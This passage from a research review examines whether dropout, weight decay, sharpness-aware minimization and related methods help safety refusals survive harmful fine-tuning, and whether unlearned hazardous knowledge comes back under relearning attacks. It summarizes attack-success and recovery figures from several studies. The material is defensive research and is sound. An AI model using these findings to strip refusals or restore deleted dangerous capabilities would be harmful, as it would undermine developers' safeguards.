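Weight averaging did best in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but that result is hard to explain from the published formula. After each update, the new average is 25% old average and 75% current weights. After ten updates, the original weights make up less than one millionth of the average, so the averaged model should be almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned one. The code may differ from the formula, or something else may have caused the improvement.

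The learning rate also matters in other studies. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless examples selected for their damaging effect. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005. Guo and colleagues used 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, so a lower rate might have preserved more refusal.

The data can matter as much as the settings. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model on two samples from ORCA, another set of harmless instructions, the attack success rates were 0% and 0.2%.

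Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), a regularizer that favors weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. The table shows attack success for the models with about 10,000 safety examples, after fine-tuning on 100 or 5,000 harmless examples.

| Training | Llama, 100 | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
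| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Both methods helped preserve refusal, but less of it survived as the dataset grew. LoRA's advantage may come from confining the changes to a few directions rather than spreading them out.

These studies provide little evidence about dropout or weight decay. Kim and colleagues set weight decay to zero, Lee and colleagues set dropout to zero, and Tian and colleagues used 5% dropout in every run. In the linear toy model, dropout during fine-tuning doesn't change the average step, because it keeps each neuron's average activation the same. Ordinary weight decay would probably be too weak to matter. With a coefficient of 0.1 and Kim and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00002, it would shrink a weight by 0.2% over 1,000 steps.

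Most methods in this area aim to keep the average safety loss low, but a low average can hide failures on particular prompts. If fine-tuning raises the margin by 2 points on nine prompts and lowers it by 10 on a tenth, the average margin rises even though the tenth prompt may now get a harmful answer. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the share of prompts on which safety gets worse.

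These settings protect refusal only if the person doing the fine-tuning wants to keep it. Kim and colleagues showed this with a small dataset that trains a model to be absolutely obedient. Fine-tuning on ten of its examples raised the attack success rate to 45.8% under default settings, while better settings kept it at zero. A company can require the better settings on its own servers, but not from someone who has downloaded the weights.

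### Defenses that need control of the training run

Tian and colleagues' defense, SAFEHOLD, is for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. The customer chooses the examples, which may all be harmful, but the company controls how the model learns from them. SAFEHOLD adds two terms to the training loss:

total loss = loss on customer data + 0.6 × anchoring loss + refusal loss

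The anchoring loss keeps the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply close to the original model's on eight fixed harmful prompts. The refusal loss trains the model to give a complete refusal to the same prompts. Each update therefore combines one customer example with eight refusals.

The researchers used SAFEHOLD while fine-tuning five models for 600 updates on 300 harmful examples. They compared it with five other defenses on requests for malicious code. The table gives average attack success rates.

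| Defense | When it acts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, not fine-tuned | – | 52.0% |
| No defense | – | 95.1% |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 93.9% |
| SafeMERGE | After fine-tuning | 82.8% |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | During fine-tuning | 73.1% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | During and after fine-tuning | 49.8% |
| LiSA | During fine-tuning | 47.4% |
| SAFEHOLD | During fine-tuning | 23.1% |

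SAFEHOLD left the models safer than they were originally. The eight repeated prompts act as further safety training. Both added terms mattered, since attack success was 71.9% with anchoring alone and 43.3% with the refusal loss alone.

Halving or doubling the weight of the refusal loss raised average attack success in all five models. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, for example, the rate was 34.8% at the chosen weight, 69.7% at half that weight and 59.2% at double. A method this sensitive might need careful tuning for new data. The models without a defense refused 59% of harmless prompts but answered 95% of the harmful ones, a strange combination that the researchers don't explain.

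SAFEHOLD's protection depends on the company including the two extra terms in every update, and someone who fine-tunes a published model can leave them out. The result therefore shows that a company can teach refusal faster than harmful data removes it, but not that refusal stored in the weights can resist an attack.

Vaccine is the only defense in the comparison that could protect published weights, because it is applied before the attack begins. It trains a model to stay safe despite small disturbances to its internal state, which is loosely similar to dropout. It lowered attack success by only about one percentage point. Vaccine's developers might have gotten better results than Tian and colleagues, who ran it themselves, but the small effect is still discouraging for the idea that noise during safety training makes refusal last.

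Like the method in *NeuronGuard*, DSA and fail-closed training spread refusal before a model's release, but the tests described earlier didn't include harmful fine-tuning afterward. As the toy example with ten neurons shows, surviving pruning is only weak evidence that refusal would survive fine-tuning.

A direct test could compare a DSA model with one that has the same refusal margin and was trained to refuse on the same data, but without dropout or masked neurons. It would fine-tune each model on increasing numbers of harmful examples and record when the model stops refusing most harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues' results suggest starting with fewer than five examples, because five were enough to do this to Llama-3.1-8B. In the linear toy model, DSA's extra neurons would bring no benefit once the margins were equal. If it still took more examples to stop the DSA model from refusing, saturation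 would be one explanation to check.

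## Whether redundancy helps unwanted capabilities survive unlearning

If redundancy can protect refusal, it might also protect dangerous knowledge that a developer wants to delete. The argument has four premises:

1. The regularizer leads the model to store hazardous knowledge in several places, any of which is enough to answer a question.
2. Unlearning damages some of these copies and misses others.
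3. The model still fails tests of the knowledge right after unlearning, so the developer thinks it is gone.
4. Brief further training brings the surviving copies back into use.

Many experiments have confirmed that unlearned models fail such tests at first and then recover quickly. But nobody appears to have tested whether a regularizer creates the copies. That would require pretraining models with and without the regularizer, then unlearning the same knowledge in each. The closest evidence is that one editing method worked less well on BERT models pretrained with dropout.

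Redundancy also doesn't explain well why unlearning can seem to work and then reverse. If any surviving copy is enough to answer a question, the model should still pass the test right after unlearning, so the failure should be visible immediately. If the model instead fails the test at first and recovers later, something must be blocking the knowledge, and one blocked copy would explain the recovery as well as ten would.

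Redundancy may not slow unlearning. In the linear toy model of fine-tuning, ten neurons that shared a margin lost it faster than one neuron, and ten full copies lasted no longer than one. The same holds if the margin measures how strongly a model favors a correct answer. Ten neurons also relearn faster, regaining a margin of 10 in 10 steps, while one neuron needs 100. So the clearest effect of spreading knowledge over more neurons might be faster relearning.

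Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured how widely hazardous knowledge is spread within three chat models. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapped activations between the two, one part of the model at a time. The most important 20% of parts accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect, and the rest was spread across many other parts.

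These figures show some spread, but not whether the parts are copies. Replacing a part's activation on a hazardous question with one from a harmless question shows whether that part is necessary, and the swap would have no effect if the part had a full backup. The opposite swap can show whether a part is sufficient. Das and Roy added the two scores, so their totals can't distinguish the redundant arrangement (6, 6, 6) from the split one (2, 2, 2).

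### Dropout and weight decay during unlearning

The most direct comparison of the two regularizers comes from Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They used nine methods to make Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They ran each method three ways: alone, with a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, and with 10% dropout at one layer.

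NPO and SimNPO make hazardous text less probable, and DPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". Each of the three has an MSE and a KL version, which use different penalties to keep the model's behavior on ordinary text close to the original. RMU, adaptive RMU and RSV push the model's internal state toward random values when it processes hazardous text.

The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

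| Method | WMDP, no regularizer | WMDP, weight decay | WMDP, dropout | MMLU, no regularizer | MMLU, weight decay | MMLU, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.4 | – | – | 58.4 | – | – |
| NPO+MSE | 26.2 | 28.2 | 51.9 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| NPO+KL | 27.2 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| DPO+MSE | 25.9 | 27.4 | 26.3 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| DPO+KL | 27.1 | 26.5 | 28.5 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
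| SimNPO+MSE | 27.1 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.2 |
| SimNPO+KL | 26.8 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 56.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| RSV | 28.4 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 56.6 | 56.3 | 57.0 |

With dropout, NPO+MSE lowered the WMDP score by only 2.5 points, compared with 28.2 without it. The MMLU score barely changed, so the model kept its general skills, but unlearning largely failed. When Dang and colleagues inserted "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong answer in ordinary questions, NPO+MSE scored 43.2% without dropout and 58.7% with it, close to the model's 59.8% before unlearning.

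Redundancy is unlikely to explain this failure, because unlearning worked normally with dropout in three similar rows. NPO+KL uses the same forgetting loss, and DPO+MSE and SimNPO+MSE use the same penalty on ordinary text. The failure is therefore specific to one combination of losses, and it could come from a badly matched setting or a single bad run. Repeating that row with several random seeds would take little compute.

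In the other eight methods, dropout changed the WMDP score by −0.3 to +1.5 points, and weight decay changed it by −0.8 to +1.8. Dropout never lowered the MMLU score, and weight decay lowered it noticeably only once, by 1.7 points with DPO+MSE. At these strengths, neither regularizer has much effect on how well unlearning appears to work.

The experiment also can't test whether regularizers create copies of knowledge, because Zephyr had learned the hazardous material before Dang and colleagues added either one. Dropout at this stage can only change how the model learns to withhold the knowledge. It might spread that learned behavior over more neurons, which would help the developer. Relearning tests would show whether it does, but the researchers ran them only for their own method, which adds random noise to the model's targets on ordinary text. Models trained with this noise relearned faster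 than models trained without it.

### Recovery points to suppression

Those relearning tests also produced better evidence about what unlearning leaves behind. Training the unlearned models only on hazardous cybersecurity text restored their biology scores too, and training only on biology restored cybersecurity. Text about software exploits can't teach virology, so the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights. Since training on one subject restored both, it probably undid something that was blocking both.

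In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made Yi-6B, an open language model, unlearn 100 sets of documents in succession. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the unlearned text and from 65.5% to 6.2% on text it was supposed to retain. Brief training on the unlearned documents brought the two scores back to 80.0% and 65.0%. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while its internal representations stay mostly intact.

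At six times the learning rate, both scores fell to zero, and the same training raised them only to about 2%. The model had probably lost the unwanted knowledge, along with everything else. A method that updates only influential weights came closest to permanent, selective forgetting. It lowered accuracy on the unwanted text to 37.8%, and further training on retained text raised it only to 46.9%. An attacker with some of the unwanted text might recover much more, since a tenth of it was enough to reverse unlearning in the main experiments.

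These results suggest that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge. They are consistent with the model having either one copy of that knowledge or several that were suppressed together.

### What makes suppression last

If suppression is the problem, a developer could try to train suppression that survives later changes to the weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, did this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the family of regularizers that includes ASAM. Write the model's weights as *θ*, a small change to them as *δ*, and the forgetting loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, as *L*. SAM minimizes:

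the largest value of *L*(*θ* + *δ*), for any *δ* no longer than *ρ*

Each training step first moves the weights a distance *ρ* in the direction that most quickly undoes the forgetting, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. To a first approximation, this adds *ρ* times the length of the gradient to the loss, so training favors weights where small changes don't bring the knowledge back.

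Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO in Zephyr-7B. They also tried changing the weights randomly and averaging them over training. The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions, so lower is better except in the last column.

| Added to NPO | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
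| SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| Random changes | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% | 46% |

SAM clearly slowed relearning, but 60 examples still restored most of the knowledge. The models had also lost many of their general skills. They scored 41% to 46% on MMLU, while Dang and colleagues measured 58.4% for the original Zephyr.

Of the methods Fan and colleagues compared, random changes to the weights are the most similar to dropout, and they helped a little. The noise tested by Dang and colleagues instead made relearning faster. The results may differ because noise protects whichever behavior the model is learning when the noise is applied. Fan and colleagues added noise to the forgetting loss, which trains the suppression to survive disturbance, while Dang and colleagues added it to the training on ordinary text.

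Later studies found less benefit from SAM. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report small and inconsistent gains, often with some loss of general ability. They offer a different explanation of why suppression is easy to undo. A model's activations on hazardous text vary a lot along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along many others, called minor components. They found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change.

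Their approximate theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along a component with variance *σ*², after *T* training steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* × *σ*² × *T*)

Here *c* is a constant. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant component, it has reversed only about 2% of the change along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the unlearning loss, so that unlearning has to change the minor ones.

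They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a demanding attack. The attacker trains the model on 80% of the unlearned material, then tests it on the other 20%. The two parts share little information, so most correct answers must come from knowledge that was already in the weights. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions. All four versions use the same basic unlearning loss. CIR is an earlier method that removes dominant components from the gradients.

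| Version | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loss | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 57.6%, so relearning almost completely reversed the basic method's unlearning. CIR provided most of the improvement, and targeting minor components without it helped only slightly. The combined version scored 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% originally, so general damage doesn't explain its resistance to relearning.

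This further supports the suppression explanation. Most of the change is along directions shared by many hazardous texts, and training on some of those texts reverses it for the others. Leftover copies could also contribute, but then it would be surprising that the choice of directions matters so much. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 middle-ranked or 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after relearning was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone.

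In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) looked at individual weights instead. As in the toy model, training on ordinary text can barely change a weight whose input is near zero on that text, so any change unlearning made to that weight should last. The protection is only partial, because an attacker who has the hazardous text can activate the weight again.

Chen and colleagues scored unlearned models by how concentrated the changes were in weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for retained text. Across 30 models, higher scores were associated with less recovery (rank correlation −0.78). The total distance the weights moved was a weaker predictor (−0.36). However, gradient-based methods all scored close to zero, so the score may mostly distinguish pruning from other methods.

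They then pruned the high-scoring weights directly. In one test, they tried to remove invented facts that Llama-3.2-1B had learned in fine-tuning, and measured how much of the forgotten text they could extract on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training on a mixture of forgotten and retained text raised the score from 0.10 to 0.74 with RMU, but only from 0.10 to 0.20 with pruning.

The low score right after pruning is some evidence against leftover copies of the facts, because the model could still have recalled them from any copy that worked on its own. But the model learned these facts in a short fine-tuning run, which may not produce the same redundancy as pretraining, and the method pruned a share of the weights in every row of the chosen matrices. Pruning can also reduce general performance. In Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and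 on MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%.

### A fresh student leaves the knowledge behind

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that recoverable knowledge lies in the old weights. The researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model represents one that has perfectly unlearned Korean. They then trained two students to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

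Both students matched the English-only model almost exactly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student with the old weights learned it quickly, while the fresh student was about as slow as the model that had never seen Korean. Models that had to forget multiplication and division gave the same result. So two models can behave the same on every test of forgetting and still differ greatly in what they retain.

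The experiment doesn't show how the old weights store Korean, because either one suppressed copy or ten would give the student a head start on relearning it. To tell these cases apart, researchers could pretrain the bilingual model at several dropout rates, measure how many neurons they must prune before it loses Korean, and then compare how fast the old-weight students relearn it. If redundancy matters, students of the models that need the most pruning should relearn fastest.

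Developers don't have a model trained on perfectly filtered data to copy, so Lee and colleagues also tried unlearning a model in the usual way and training a fresh student on its outputs. This made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. But if the first model was unlearned poorly, the student can inherit its weaknesses. The arithmetic model unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, and its student was less resistant to relearning than the others.

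Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers tested a compromise that damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

A larger *α* slowed relearning and lengthened the repair. At the strongest settings, the model was as robust as one trained on filtered data and took 60–80% of the compute. The amount of noise, *β*, mattered much less than *α*. The method worked even with *β* = 0, which only shrinks every weight by the same proportion.

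Weight decay also shrinks every weight, but far more gently. Shrinking the weights once by 25% is equivalent to about 14,000 steps of weight decay at Kimi K2's peak learning rate, with no gradient updates pushing the weights back. Ordinary weight decay may do so little in unlearning because it never damages the old weights enough for the model to need rebuilding.

Lee and colleagues used the 25% shrinkage on Gemma-2-2B to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. This slowed relearning but lowered MMLU by 4.9 points on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The repair used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, so a company with more data might do better. In their smaller models, SAM held up poorly against 500 steps of relearning.

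### How dropout can confine knowledge

A developer could instead train a model to store unwanted knowledge in a chosen part, then delete that part. Ordinary dropout doesn't do this. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) trained ten small language models at each of several dropout rates from 0% to 90% and found no statistically significant reduction in unintended memorization. It measured how much the models memorized, not how many neurons were involved, so its results don't rule out the extra copies that Liu and colleagues suspect.

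A small change to dropout reverses its effect. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) introduced example-tied dropout for image classifiers. Some neurons are always on, and the rest form a memorization pool, from which each training example activates the same few neurons every time. When the researchers switched off the whole pool after training, the networks largely lost what they had memorized about individual examples, such as wrong labels, but kept the general patterns. Networks trained with standard dropout still fitted the wrong labels.

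Suppose the pool has 100 neurons, 10 are on at a time, and the network trains on an example 20 times. With random dropout, each neuron is on in about 2 of the 20 passes, so the network has to use many of them. With tied dropout, the same 10 neurons are on in all 20 passes, and the other 90 are off each time.

The variance formula for dropout shows the same thing. Dropout pushes a network to spread computation because random masks add noise, and a mask that never changes for a given example adds no noise on that example. Details peculiar to one example are also more likely to survive in the tied neurons, because few other examples update them. Every example updates the neurons that are always on, and these updates tend to overwrite whatever helps only one example.

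*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applied the idea to language models trained on short stories, some of them repeated many times. A model trained the ordinary way memorized the repeated stories, with a loss close to zero. With the paper's method, switching off the memorization neurons raised that loss to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them, so the separation was incomplete. The loss on new stories stayed comparable to ordinary training. Late in training, the loss on repeated stories measured with the memorization neurons off started to rise, which is consistent with further training overwriting what the shared neurons had memorized.

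### Confining hazardous knowledge

Tying neurons to single documents wouldn't isolate a subject such as virology, which appears in many documents. *Gradient Routing* (2024) instead chooses which parts of the network each kind of data can update. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method by reserving some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject and treating three kinds of text differently:

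- On text labeled as hazardous, the whole model runs, but training updates only the reserved parts.
- On text labeled as ordinary, the reserved parts are off, so the model learns to do without them.
- On unlabeled text, training proceeds normally.

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved parts to zero. Unlabeled hazardous text does less harm than it would with data filtering, because the reserved parts already handle the subject and absorb most of the updates. In small models trained on English and Spanish stories, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

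Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then measured how much biology text the model needed to match one that had never unlearned the subject.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, after pretraining | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
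| Reserved parts, set to zero | 92 million tokens |

The method needed about 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge. RMU's early recovery is consistent with suppression, while the model with deleted parts had to learn biology almost from scratch.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module and updated the rest of the model half the time. They also switched on one random module for 20% of ordinary batches. This works like dropout for whole modules and trains ordinary skills to work with or without them.

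Removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, even after the model was retrained on 512 text sequences. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak attack. More training should restore part of the knowledge, even in a model trained on filtered data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between having and lacking knowledge of a module's subject grew with model size.

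### Spreading refusal and confining knowledge in one model

DSA, the safety-training method that switches off existing refusal neurons, is similar to these methods. Each switches off some parts of the model while it learns a behavior, so that the behavior no longer depends on them.

| Method | What is off | What the model is learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | Random neurons | Everything | No single neuron is essential |
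| DSA | Neurons that already support refusal, plus random ones | Refusal and ordinary answers | Other neurons learn to refuse |
| Example-tied dropout | Other examples' memorization neurons | One example | Its peculiarities stay in its own neurons |
| Reserved parts | Parts set aside for a hazardous subject | Ordinary text | Ordinary skills don't need those parts |

A developer could use both by confining hazardous subjects to modules during pretraining, deleting those modules, and only then teaching refusal with DSA. Ordinary dropout during pretraining need not interfere, because deleting a module removes every copy of the hazardous knowledge inside it. However, copies outside the module would survive. In the method of Roland and colleagues, half of the hazardous batches also update the rest of the model, and dropout could spread the knowledge that leaks there. A developer who uses dropout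 might have to lower that share.

Distillation would also have to come before the refusal training. A fresh student learns to match its teacher's outputs but need not copy the arrangement of neurons that produces them. It might refuse as often as a DSA-trained teacher but depend on far fewer neurons.

Deleting the knowledge might weaken refusal, since a model that knows little virology may not recognize a dangerous question about it. That matters less if the model can't answer anyway, but an attacker could supply the missing facts in the prompt. Deletion also doesn't prevent the model from helping with fraud or harassment, which require little specialized knowledge, so the model would still need durable refusals.

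Nobody appears to have tried the combination. A first test could pretrain two models, one with removable modules and one without, then give one copy of each ordinary refusal training and another copy DSA. Judging by Han and colleagues' training times, pretraining an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens should take about a day on one machine with eight H100s, though a model that small may not learn to refuse very well. For each of the four resulting models, the researchers would measure how many neurons they must prune to end refusal and how much hazardous text it takes to restore the deleted subject. Pretraining both models again with dropout would then test the missing premise that dropout leaves extra copies of hazardous knowledge where deletion can't reach them.
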